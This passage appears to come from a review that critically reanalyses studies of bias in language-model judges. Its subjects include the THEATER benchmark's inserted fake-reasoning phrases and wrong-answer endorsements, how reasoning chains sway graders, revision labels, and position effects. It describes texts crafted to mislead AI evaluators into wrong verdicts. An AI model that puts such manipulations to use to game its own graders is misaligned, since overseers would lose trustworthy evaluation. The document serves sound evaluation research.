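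The printed robustness rates for exam questions must have counted every change of option, whatever the audit's formula implies. Llama's accuracy on Chemistry fell from 0.40 to 0.20 after the authority cue, and its robustness rate was 0.27. If only changes between right and wrong counted, at most 60 verdicts in 100 could have changed, so the rate could not have been below 0.40. The tester evidently compared the letters the judge chose. A judge that guesses among ten options will often change its letter by chance, so its robustness rate will be low even without a cue.

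The distraction test is a rough substitute for the missing repeat, since a sentence about hiking gives a judge little reason to prefer one option over another. On Chemistry, GPT-4o kept its verdict in only about 40% of cases under distraction, 37% under the false majority and 40% under the invented expert. By this measure, neither cue disturbed its verdicts much more than the irrelevant sentence did, and nearly all the changes look like guessing. R1's robustness rates were far higher, but the cues had a visible effect on it. It kept 92% of its Chemistry verdicts under distraction, 82% under the majority and 79% under the expert, so the cues changed about 10 to 13 more verdicts in 100 than distraction did.

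The same comparison gives a different result on the preference sets. R1 kept 87% of its verdicts on average in the distraction test, 90% under the authority cue and 77% under the bandwagon cue. A bracketed citation flipped no more verdicts than an irrelevant sentence did, while a claimed majority flipped about 10 in 100 more. As a substitute, the distraction test probably understates how consistent R1 is, because it may have mixed in some position bias. If so, the effect of the majority is larger than 10 in 100.

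Later work partly agrees with these results. *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*, which tests judges with counterfeit reasoning, also found reasoning models more robust than general ones on factual tasks. It found them less robust on subjective tasks, but R1's results against V3 under a false majority do not support this. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, thinking had an advantage for every cue tested, including the bandwagon cue, which matches the direction of R1's advantage over V3.

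## Phrases that imitate reasoning and labels that claim revision

Wang and colleagues suspected that reasoning models favour the later of two answers because they learn to treat whatever comes last as the conclusion. To test this, they put the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the answers in each preference pair and ran the order test again. The phrase moved the DeepSeek judges towards the later answer, an effect the researchers named "superficial reflection bias".

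Other explanations fit the result equally well. The phrase comes directly after the first answer, so a judge may read it as the end of that answer, and an answer that ends in "wait, wait, wait" is worse. Any stray sentence in that position might have the same effect. The audit did not compare the phrase with a neutral one of similar length. It reports the test only for DeepSeek's models, including V3, which has no reasoning training and whose judgments shifted in the same way.

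### Six kinds of counterfeit reasoning

Much the same team then built a benchmark, THEATER, around the idea. *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 judge models on six kinds of inserted text. An earlier version was titled *Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias*.

| Inserted text | Place | Example |
|---|---|---|
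| Wait cue | Between the answers | "wait wait", between "The sky is blue" and "The sky is green" |
| Thinking statement | Between the answers | "Let me think.", between 2+2=4 and 2+2=5 |
| Reconsideration | Between the answers | "However, on the second thought.", between Paris and London as the capital of France |
| Shallow reasoning | After both answers | "Most experts agree B is correct, as it is commonly cited." |
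| Deep reasoning | After both answers | A few steps concluding that 2+2=5 holds in non-standard number systems |
| Fake reflection | After both answers | "Initially, I thought A was correct", followed by a change of mind in favour of B |

The texts inserted between the answers are short phrases that favor neither answer, while those inserted after the answers are arguments that always support the wrong one. Claude 3.5 wrote the inserted texts, so the team did not use it as a judge.

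Ten of the judges are reasoning models: R1, four smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it, QwQ-32B from Alibaba's Qwen family, and OpenAI's o1-mini, o1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. The seven general models are V3, four sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5. The newest judges date from August 2025. The items come from the same eight sets as in the April audit, 100 from each, but THEATER reduces each exam question from ten options to two, the correct one and a random wrong one, so a judge that guesses gets about half of them right.

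### What the short phrases did

Nearly every judge lost accuracy on the preference tasks when a short phrase stood between the answers, with the worst losses between 10 and 15 points. On factual tasks, most losses were between 2 and 9 points. The most striking case was o1, which fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on preference tasks but stayed accurate on factual ones. The four preference sets hold 400 items in total, so this 14-point fall is more than three standard errors, regardless of how many individual verdicts flipped.

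Wang and colleagues conclude that general models resist these phrases better, with a robustness rate about 10 points higher. Their detailed results show a 10-point gap only on Truthy-DPO, and a gap of 3 to 5 points on the other seven sets. The next table averages their figures over the three phrases and over the four sets of each kind.

| Judges | Points lost, preference | Robustness rate, preference | Points lost, factual | Robustness rate, factual |
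|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7.3 | 0.80 | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning | 5.1 | 0.75 | 2.6 | 0.84 |

The reasoning models changed more verdicts but lost less accuracy. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which says reasoning models suffer sharper drops on preference tasks, though an appendix acknowledges that their drops are smaller overall. The paper's summary of the losses gives larger numbers than its accuracies imply. On Truthy-DPO, for example, it lists a loss of 14 points for general models, but the accuracies printed above it give 9. General models also lose slightly more on average in that summary.

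In every short-phrase test the wrong answer came second, so each flip from right to wrong was also a move from the earlier answer to the later one. On preference tasks, reasoning models flipped 25 of every 100 verdicts and their accuracy fell by 5 points, so about 15 verdicts must have moved to the later answer and 10 to the earlier one. Among general models, about 13 moved later and 6 earlier. The phrase should produce a net shift towards the later answer, and that shift was 5 verdicts for reasoning models and 7 for general ones. The extra flips in both directions look like ordinary variation between runs at temperature 0.7. THEATER includes no plain repeat of the prompts, so nobody can subtract that variation, but these numbers give no reason to think that the phrase affects reasoning models more strongly as a group.

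Fixing the order also leaves it unclear what the phrase does to a judge. Let $d_1$ be the change in accuracy when the right answer comes first, and $d_2$ the change when it comes second. Then

$$\text{pull towards the later answer} = \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}, \qquad \text{general change in accuracy} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}.$$

THEATER measured only $d_1$. Suppose a judge loses 10 points. If it would gain 10 with the order reversed, the phrase only moves it towards the later answer. If it would also lose 10 with the order reversed, the phrase makes the judge worse without favouring either position.

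A fixed answer order can make a judge's scores badly misleading. With a short phrase in the prompt, o1-mini scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on Truthy-DPO, where no other judge exceeded 0.78. These scores are doubtful because Truthy-DPO has noisy labels and o1-mini was among the weakest judges on other tests. The most likely explanation is that o1-mini picked the first answer almost every time, or that the program recorded a first answer whenever it could not read the reply. Because the correct answer always came first in this test, either fault would produce a near-perfect score.

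By contrast, V3 averaged only 0.34 on Truthy-DPO over the three phrases, choosing the later, wrong answer about two times in three. In the April audit's order test, it had scored 0.59 on the same dataset with the right answer first and no phrase. The two tests may have drawn different samples, but chance is unlikely to produce a 25-point gap. R1 scored 0.67 with the phrases against 0.73 in the April test, and GPT-4o scored 0.71 against 0.69, both differences within chance. If the comparison holds, the phrases influenced V3, the general DeepSeek model, much more than R1, the reasoning one. That agrees with the April order test, where V3 also favored the later answer more than R1 did.

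The pilot test that motivated THEATER is weaker evidence than its summary suggests. The team put "let me think" between two answers to each of 100 history questions. They report much larger accuracy drops for reasoning models, but the drops are mostly in the small models. o1-mini's accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.67, and the two smallest R1 distillations lost 5 and 6 points. R1 itself gained 4 points and V3 gained 3. None of these changes reaches two standard errors. The two figures for o1 can't both be right, because a 6-point drop in accuracy requires at least 6 changed verdicts in 100, while a robustness rate of 0.96 means at most 4 changed.

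The models in the pilot differed most clearly in robustness rate, which was 0.95 for V3 and 0.99 for GPT-4o but only 0.62 for o1-mini and the smallest distillation. That distillation got 53% of the questions right before the phrase was added, barely better than guessing between two options. Two runs of such a judge would often disagree even without the phrase.

A neutral control phrase would have helped here as well. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether notes about an assistant's identity would bias typed decision models, and they included a control note that described the assistant as a software engineer. In the median model, the control note changed about 4 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, as many as the notes about gender, religion or refugee status did. An inserted sentence can thus change a few verdicts whatever it says. Reasoning models lost 5 points on preference tasks and under 3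 on factual ones when the short phrases were inserted, so the interruption, rather than the resemblance to thought, could explain much of the effect.

### What the added arguments did

The arguments placed after both answers had far larger effects. THEATER randomized the order of the answers here, which avoids the problem with the short phrases. On preference tasks, reasoning models kept only 40% of their verdicts when the prompt ended with a one-line endorsement of the wrong answer, and 60% when it ended with a fake reflection. The next table gives accuracy under each argument for the two sets where the paper reports it.

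| Judges and set | No inserted text | One-line endorsement | Multi-step argument | Fake reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Truthy-DPO | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning, Truthy-DPO | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| General, Chemistry | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Reasoning, Chemistry | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The losses are approximate because the column without inserted text comes from the short-phrase tests, where the order was fixed. They are still clearly large. General models lost more than 35 points on Chemistry, and reasoning models lost about 20. On Truthy-DPO the two groups lost about the same. The abstract of the revised paper describes the short phrases as the most harmful texts, but the paper's results suggest that the arguments did more harm, as the abstract of the earlier version stated.

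The one-line endorsement combines a bandwagon cue with an authority cue. The team asked Claude 3.5 for a sentence that sounds like "a vague appeal to authority, popularity, or general correctness", and their sample sentences include claims that many experts agree or that most reliable sources point to the answer. This is hardly fake reasoning, since it contains no steps that a judge could mistake for an argument. Yet it did more damage than a multi-step argument on Truthy-DPO and about as much on Chemistry.

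The pattern suggests that endorsing the wrong answer causes most of the drop in accuracy. Short phrases that look like thinking but endorse nothing lowered accuracy by a few points. The one-line text, which endorses the wrong answer without looking like thinking, lowered it by 16 to 36 points. The longer arguments do both, and they lowered accuracy no more than the one-line text did. THEATER cannot fully separate the two influences, because it has no condition in which a long piece of false reasoning makes no recommendation, or in which an endorsement supports the right answer. Some of the longer texts are also poor examples. One text classed as "deep reasoning", on an enthalpy question, describes a standard method for the calculation and names neither option.

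A judge that answered at random would keep 50% of its verdicts, so chance alone can't explain a rate of 40%, and this result stands without a repeat of the plain prompt. If Truthy-DPO is typical of the preference sets, 60 verdicts in 100 changed while accuracy fell by 19 points, so about 40 verdicts went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right, against the answer that the text recommended. Some judges may distrust an anonymous endorsement, as the typed decision models distrusted invented citations. The count may instead be faulty. If the order of the answers changed between the two runs and the program compared letters, it would have counted many unchanged verdicts as flips.

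Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off, with reasoning models withstanding arguments better on factual tasks and worse on preference tasks. The Chemistry averages fit the hypothesis that a model that can solve a problem has grounds to reject a bad argument about it, but the results for individual judges fit it less well. The table compares the Chemistry accuracy of four reasoning models with that of general models from the same companies, with separate averages for the three short phrases and the three arguments.

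| Reasoning model | Short phrases | Arguments | General model | Short phrases | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.88 | 0.32 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.62 | GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.52 | GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.67 |

R1 resisted the argument, while V3 followed it two times in three, a contrast as strong as any in the April audit. QwQ-32B clearly could do the chemistry, since it chose correctly 88% of the time with a short phrase in the prompt. But once an argument recommended the wrong answer, it chose that answer in two thirds of cases, no better than the general Qwen model of the same size. GPT-5 and o1 lost about 30 points each and finished below their general counterparts. A judge therefore has to rely on its own solution over the text in front of it, as well as be able to solve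 the problem. The reasoning models differ widely in whether they rely on their own solutions.

The size of the effects also differs between the two halves of the benchmark. For reasoning models on Truthy-DPO with the wait cue, one table gives an average accuracy of 0.57 and another gives 0.67. o1-mini's suspicious scores explain only a third of that gap. Differences of a few points between the groups are therefore unreliable, but the effect of the arguments is large enough to remain credible.

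### Showing the judge a real reasoning chain

The reasoning in THEATER is invented. Reasoning models produce a real chain of thought with each answer, so developers face the related question of whether a judge should see it too. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked judge models whether an answer was correct, once showing only the answer and once also showing the chain of thought. They used 500 questions from each of four datasets, two of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The answers came from three sizes of Qwen3 and from DeepSeek-V3.1.

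The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was right and "uncertain" otherwise. The next table covers Natural Questions, a set of questions with short factual answers. It shows the percentage of answers each judge accepted and the percentage of its verdicts that were correct, without and with the chain. Qwen3-8B got 23% of the questions right, and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46%.

| Judge | Accepts Qwen3-8B's answers | Verdicts correct | Accepts DeepSeek-V3.1's answers | Verdicts correct |
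|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58 → 88 | 58 → 33 | 47 → 94 | 76 → 51 |
| GPT-4o | 44 → 41 | 74 → 74 | 53 → 92 | 88 → 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56 → 35 | 63 → 76 | 46 → 96 | 80 → 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 → 19 | 76 → 84 | 49 → 70 | 90 → 56 |

The weak judge accepted almost anything that came with reasoning. The stronger judges used Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains to find mistakes, and two of them became more accurate. Their advantage disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the chains. GPT-4o then accepted 92% of the answers, half of them wrong, and its accuracy fell from 88% to 52%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well ordered even when they lead to a wrong answer. A judge can therefore catch bad reasoning from a weaker model and still accept it from a stronger one, which is a problem for anyone who uses a judge to grade the newest models.

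The reasoning chains contain the kind of phrase that THEATER imitates. When Qwen3-8B was asked what year Toyota first came to the United States, its chain mentioned both 1957 and 1958, included a remark about needing to make sure, and ended on 1958. The dataset's answer is 1957.

On easy questions, the same weakness can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B answered about 94% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. When the Qwen3-8B judge saw the chains behind those answers, it accepted 99% of the answers, so its accuracy rose from 75% to 95%. Tu and colleagues then built a set of 140 harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On this set, seeing the chains raised the judge's acceptance rate from 71% to 92% and lowered its accuracy from 68% to 58%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the same set fell from 96% to 90%.

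In another experiment, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the chains, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. Of the answers being judged, 45% were correct. With the sentences at the start of the chain, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, Qwen3-8B's from 91% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. Placing the sentences at the end lowered the rate less for GPT-4o (to 39%) and Qwen3-8B (to 86%). Making the sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100, lowered most rates further, but the rates did not fall steadily as the number of false sentences grew.

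If a few irrelevant words lower a judge's opinion of the answer they accompany, then "wait, wait, wait" after the first answer could shift verdicts to the second even if the judge doesn't mistake the phrase for real thought. The evidence is indirect, because these judges graded one answer at a time and the irrelevant sentences were inside a chain. An easy test would be to put the phrase after the second answer, which should shift verdicts to the first if the phrase counts against whichever answer it follows.

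To save computation, Tu and colleagues had every judge give its verdict without reasoning first, including GLM-Z1-32B, a reasoning model. On Natural Questions, GLM-Z1-32B accepted 32% of Qwen3-8B's answers without the reasoning chains and 64% with them, while its accuracy fell from 79% to 53%. The experiment measures how judges respond to another model's reasoning, but not whether reasoning for themselves would help them resist it. The results also reflect confidence as much as belief, since a judge that replies "uncertain" after reading a muddled chain has not called the answer wrong.

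It is also unclear how a judge should use a reasoning chain. The task was to grade the answer, and a correct answer can follow from faulty steps, so a judge that rejects it because of those steps makes an error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this error more often when it saw Qwen3-8B's chains, rejecting a correct answer on 10% of Natural Questions items, up from 2%. But when a judge doesn't know the answer, the quality of the reasoning is often the best evidence available. Unlike answer order, a chain carries information, and the failure is that judges give too much weight to its polish.

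Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B accepted their own answers about as often when they judged them straight after answering (61% and 72%) as when they read their own chain as outside judges (62% and 71%). As outside judges without the chain, they accepted 54% and 60%. The 32B model did not show this pattern, accepting about 80% or more in every condition.

### Labels that claim revision

A refinement cue presents an answer to the judge as an improved version of an earlier one. It resembles a fake reflection, in which the writer claims to have reconsidered the verdict, but here the claim is about the answer. Ye and colleagues tested its effect in CALM under the name "refinement-aware" bias. The judge scores answers instead of comparing pairs, on 500 questions from three sources: a commonsense quiz, the website Quora, and TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions.

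The procedure compares the scores a judge gives to an original answer, to a refined version alone, and to the same refined version shown with the original and labeled as a refinement of it. In the example from Ye and colleagues, these scores are 6, 7 and 8. The first one-point increase reflects a better text, but the second is bias, because the refined answer did not change.

The general models tested in CALM raised their scores without mentioning the refinement, so they may have rationalized the cue's effect. Researchers therefore have reason to repeat the test on models whose thinking traces they can read.

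The design has a weakness because a judge that sees the history also sees the weaker original, and an answer may look better beside a poor draft even if nobody calls it a revision. To separate the two effects, a tester could label an answer as revised without showing the draft, then show the draft and the answer together without the label.

The extra point may not be an error. In CALM the claim of revision was true, and answers that somebody has checked and corrected are probably better on average, so a judge that can't verify every statement might reasonably trust a revised answer more. But the judge already has the revised text, and most of what revision improves should be visible there. The label also has the same practical problem as a false majority, because anyone can write that an answer went through careful review.

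The tests from 2026 that reuse or extend CALM's catalogue leave out this cue. Lukassen and colleagues tested for nine of the twelve biases in eight typed decision models and seven language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6.1 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Two of the seven reason in a hidden trace before they reply, and the researchers set that reasoning to low effort. They left out refinement awareness because, they said, it concerns a judge's own reasoning or answers, and typed decision models write neither. That is a reason to skip CALM's procedure for the typed decision models, but those models could still read a label that claims revision, and so could the seven language models. All of the tests were pairwise, whereas CALM's refinement test needs scores.

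BiasScope, by Lai and colleagues, compares answers in pairs and rewrites the rejected one, so its design does not compare an answer's score with and without a revision history. Its seven target judges were Qwen2.5 in three sizes, InternLM3-8B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B can reason, but Lai and colleagues ran it with thinking off. The April 2025 audit and THEATER tested reasoning models on other cues. None of these audits tested the refinement cue on a reasoning model, so it is unknown whether deliberation protects a judge from it.

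The closest evidence on claims of revision is THEATER's fake reflection, where the prompt claims that somebody reconsidered and changed their mind. With this text, reasoning models scored 0.58 on Chemistry, compared with 0.39 for general models, and 0.53 on Truthy-DPO, compared with 0.56. Reasoning models might likewise handle a claim of revision better than general models only where they can check the answer. CALM's refinement items include many open questions from Quora, where there is little to check.

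## Qwen3 judges with thinking switched on and off

R1 and V3 were trained differently, which complicates comparisons between them. A hybrid model avoids this problem because the same weights can answer the same prompts with or without a thinking phase. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, September 2025, revised May 2026) tests judge models this way and provides the strongest evidence that thinking protects a verdict from bias.

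The judges were three of Alibaba's hybrid Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. Its Chat category contains ordinary requests, while Chat Hard includes pairs built to mislead a judge, such as a correct answer beside an eloquent wrong one. Safety mixes requests that a model should refuse with harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. Reasoning contains mathematics and code in six programming languages, which a judge can check most directly.

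When Jayarao and colleagues switched thinking on, they also lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, as Qwen recommends, so chance may change verdicts at different rates in the two modes. The judge also wrote more than a verdict when thinking was off. By their estimates, the 4B model's output took a fifth to a third as much computation as its input, far too much for a single letter. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which included Qwen3-4B in its tests, found that models can keep reasoning in their visible reply after a user switches thinking off. The experiment therefore compares a long trace with a short explanation. It also measures only the effect of writing the trace, because both modes share whatever the model gained from reasoning training.

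### Verdicts that stay the same

Jayarao and colleagues tested robustness only on the 4B model. Their "consistency" is the robustness rate, not the consistency rate between identical runs. The table gives the robustness rate as a percentage averaged over the categories, then the change in points within each category when thinking is on.

| Change to the prompt | Without thinking | With thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
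|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order | 83.4 | 91.3 | 0.0 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +20.0 |
| Bandwagon | 86.6 | 91.8 | +1.3 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +11.1 |
| Model name ("identity" in the paper) | 91.2 | 93.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 | +0.9 | +10.1 |
| Demographic note ("diversity") | 87.8 | 93.2 | −0.1 | +8.6 | +1.5 | +11.6 |
| Random sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 | +0.7 | +5.0 | +0.5 | +12.2 |
| Padding of the rejected answer | 73.9 | 83.5 | not tested | +12.4 | not tested | +6.8 |

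Thinking raised every average, but most of the gain came from the Reasoning category. Without that category, the average gain would be about 4 points for answer order and 3 for the bandwagon cue, and the model-name result would be slightly worse with thinking. The 2-point drop for model names on Chat Hard is probably chance, since it would amount to five verdicts if the 1,000 items in the cue tests were split equally among the four categories. Ordinary chat had little room for improvement because the judge already kept about 95% of its verdicts there without thinking.

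Jayarao and colleagues do not report rerunning the prompts unchanged, so the random sentence serves as a rough baseline, as the hiking sentence did for R1. The random sentence describes an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter and is popular with the staff. The bandwagon cue changed 2.6 more verdicts per 100 than this sentence did without thinking, and 2.0 more with it. On Chat Hard the difference was 4.9 without thinking and 4.7 with it. Thinking made the judge steadier in general, but there is almost no sign that it made the judge less responsive to a false majority in particular.

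On the Reasoning items, the judge without thinking changed about 16 verdicts in 100 after the false majority and the same share after the shelter story, so the 11-point gain against the bandwagon cue is mostly a gain in stability. A steadier judge is still more useful, but calling it "more robust to bandwagon bias" overstates the result.

The evidence that thinking reduces bias is stronger for answer order. Without thinking, swapping the answers changed 5.8 more verdicts per 100 than the random sentence did, and with thinking it changed only 2.5 more. On Reasoning items the difference fell from 8.0 to 0.2, so the order effect nearly disappeared where the judge could work out the answer. On Chat Hard it fell only from 11.3 to 9.0. The shelter story may have swayed some verdicts. If so, these differences understate the effect of the cues.

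### Accuracy, safety and cost

Jayarao and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a preference for one position can't inflate the accuracy figures. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
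| | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at every model size. It also caused some errors, but far fewer than it removed. On Chat Hard, turning thinking on corrected the 4B judge's answer on 22.5% of items and made a right answer wrong on 4.0%. On a sample of the benchmark translated into 23 languages, thinking raised the 4B model's average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, again with no gain on ordinary chat. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found the same advantage for thinking in Qwen3-8B judges trained on a larger model's verdicts.

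The 0.6B model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety in both modes, which Jayarao and colleagues describe as worse than random. Unreadable replies may explain part of the shortfall. With thinking on, 7% of its Chat Hard replies and 4% of its Safety replies lacked a verdict in the expected format. If the program counted these as wrong, the model was right on about half of the readable ones, which is no better than chance. Thinking did not help on these two tasks, but it raised the model's scores by 19 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, so its failure depends on the task as well as on its size.

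On safety, adding a rubric (a written checklist) to the prompt worked better than thinking for the 4B and 1.7B judges. The rubric raised the 4B judge's score to 95.3% without thinking, compared with 87.7% with thinking and no rubric. The 1.7B judge scored 84.5% with the rubric and 71.7% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues report this advantage across model sizes, but the rubric lowered the 0.6B model's score to 44.0%.

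Jayarao and colleagues attribute the success to the structure that a checklist provides for a policy question. Their rubrics also contained much of the answer. They wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and those for unsafe requests state that the correct behaviour is to refuse. One is for a subset "where all prompts must be refused". A developer who already knew which requests to refuse would have less need for a judge. The result shows that a judge can apply a stated policy, which is useful, but the comparison is unfair to a judge that had to decide whether refusal was right.

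The 4B judge used only 1.8 times as much computation with thinking as without it, because most of the computation in the basic setup goes to reading two full answers. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took 8.2 times as much computation and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. Taking a majority of three verdicts tripled the computation for a gain of less than 1 point, which suggests that most of the errors were not random. Adding a reference answer written by Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised accuracy by 6.2 points with 1.4 times the computation, not counting the computation used to write it.

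These theoretical estimates assign all three sizes the same computation for reading a prompt, although a 4B model does far more work per word than a 0.6B one, so only ratios within one size are meaningful. Thinking multiplied the computation spent on output by about four to seven. A model writes its output one token at a time, so the delay for a user grows by more than the factor of 1.8.

### Consistent and wrong

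A judge that always chose the more eloquent answer would pass every order test. Because the accuracy figures cover both orders, they can show how often the 4B judge was consistently wrong. Let $a$ be the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, $b$ the share it judged wrongly in both, and $c$ the share on which its verdict changed. If both measures cover the same pairs, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{consistency} = a + b = 1 - c,$$

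so $a$ is the accuracy minus half of $c$. The table gives the resulting percentages without and with thinking.

| Category | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 92.7 → 93.7 | 2.5 → 1.5 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Chat Hard | 46.5 → 68.8 | 26.3 → 11.2 | 27.2 → 20.0 |
| Safety | 78.6 → 84.4 | 10.3 → 9.0 | 11.1 → 6.6 |
| Reasoning | 65.3 → 94.3 | 11.2 → 2.1 | 23.6 → 3.6 |

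On Chat Hard, more than a third of the stable verdicts were wrong without thinking, compared with about one in seven with it, so thinking made the judge more accurate as well as more stable. On Safety, the judge with thinking on was still wrong in both orders on 9 pairs in 100, which is more than the number of pairs whose verdict depended on order. Swapping the answers would not reveal these errors. The same calculation is impossible for the other cues because Jayarao and colleagues report how many verdicts changed but not how many were correct afterwards.

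### Larger models

All three Qwen3 judges are small, and small models may gain the most from thinking. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that compare two answers about an image on one criterion at a time, including the hybrid model InternVL3.5 with thinking on and off. On reasoning tasks, thinking raised the 8B version's accuracy from 62.0% to 65.9% but lowered the 38B version's from 71.4% to 69.8%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that larger models already follow the criteria without thinking. Their test measures agreement with human verdicts, not resistance to cues.

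Tests of how cues affect the same larger models with thinking on and off give mixed results. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examined how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources. In three of the four models, thinking increased the effect of a plausible-sounding methodology compared with a minimal description. In Qwen3 32B the effect rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on the paper's index, but a plausible methodology can be a fair reason to trust a source. With or without thinking, all four models gave sources with impossible statistics almost the same score as sources with valid ones. This is harder to defend, especially with thinking on, because a long reasoning trace gives a model room to check the numbers.

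*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) is more favourable to thinking, which reduced demographic inconsistency in moral verdicts in three of five frontier models and increased it in none. However, the amount of thinking differed greatly between models, which limits the on/off comparison. The average trace ran from 33 tokens (pieces of words) for the Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the thinking budget on general tests of cognitive bias and found no family in which the reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart.

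### Choices with no right answer

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, July 2026) suggests the opposite about answer order. Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. They showed every pair in both orders and estimated a position effect $\alpha$, the first option's constant advantage in log-odds. A model that finds two portfolios equally attractive chooses the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is one half when $\alpha$ is zero.

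Most of their tests allowed only a one-letter answer. In an additional test, they prompted four models to explain their reasoning before choosing.

| Model | $\alpha$ without reasoning | $\alpha$ with reasoning | Chance of choosing the first of two equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% → 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% → 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% → 89% |
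| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | −1.14 | 58% → 24% |

The position effect grew with reasoning in all four models and reversed direction in Qwen3-8B. Reasoning also made the choices more decisive, which enlarges every effect on this scale. Dividing $\alpha$ by the estimated effect of one percentage point of expected return corrects for this. For Llama, first place was worth about 4.5 points of return without reasoning and 14 with it. For Ministral the value rose from 3.9 to 6.4, and for Gemma from 2.9 to 8.2. Qwen's went from 1.0 in favour of the first option to 1.9 in favour of the second. The growth is therefore real, but the reversal in Qwen is less secure, because on random samples of portfolio pairs Qwen already favoured the second option without reasoning, with an average $\alpha$ of −0.99.

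The result does not contradict the Qwen3-4B findings, because the tasks differ. A choice between more return and less risk has no correct answer that reasoning could find. Buchanan and Foster tested seven models without reasoning. When one portfolio was better on both counts, position decided none of 1,260 choices. When the choice required a trade-off, position decided 14%, and when the options were about equally attractive, it decided 42%. Position matters most when a model has little other basis for choosing, and a longer explanation of a near-tie adds little that could settle it. The RewardBench gains fit this account, since they were largest on mathematics and code.

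The judges also reasoned differently. Llama 3.1, Ministral 3 and Gemma 2 were general models prompted to explain themselves, whereas the Qwen3-4B judge used a thinking phase developed in training. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when models had to compare two options directly, prompting them to reason step by step strengthened their preference for particular options and made it vary less with the wording of the question. Those models would therefore have scored better on a measure of consistency, even though their preferences had grown stronger.

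The two studies differ in both task and type of reasoning, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. Testing Qwen3-8B could separate the two effects, because the model can answer directly, explain its answer when prompted, or use its trained thinking phase. Running all three modes on both portfolio choices and RewardBench pairs would show whether trained thinking reduces the position effect when a task has no answer to check.

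## Answer order and frontier judges in 2026

Strong models can still show position bias in 2026 tests, even though they now solve many of the problems on which earlier judges wavered. The amount can vary greatly by task for the same model. Swapping the order of the two options changes about 4 in 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts when it compares chat answers, but 47 in 100 when it compares designs for a machine learning experiment.

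### Pairs that differ by one planted flaw

The higher figure comes from Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, who tested whether models can tell a sound experiment from a subtly broken one. They started with 981 oral and spotlight papers from the main machine learning conferences. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted an experiment from a paper, and their program turned it into a written proposal. Opus 4.6 then planned one methodological flaw and edited it into a copy of the proposal. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text. Further model calls checked that the original proposal matched the paper, that the edit changed the experiment, and that a reader could find the flaw without the paper.

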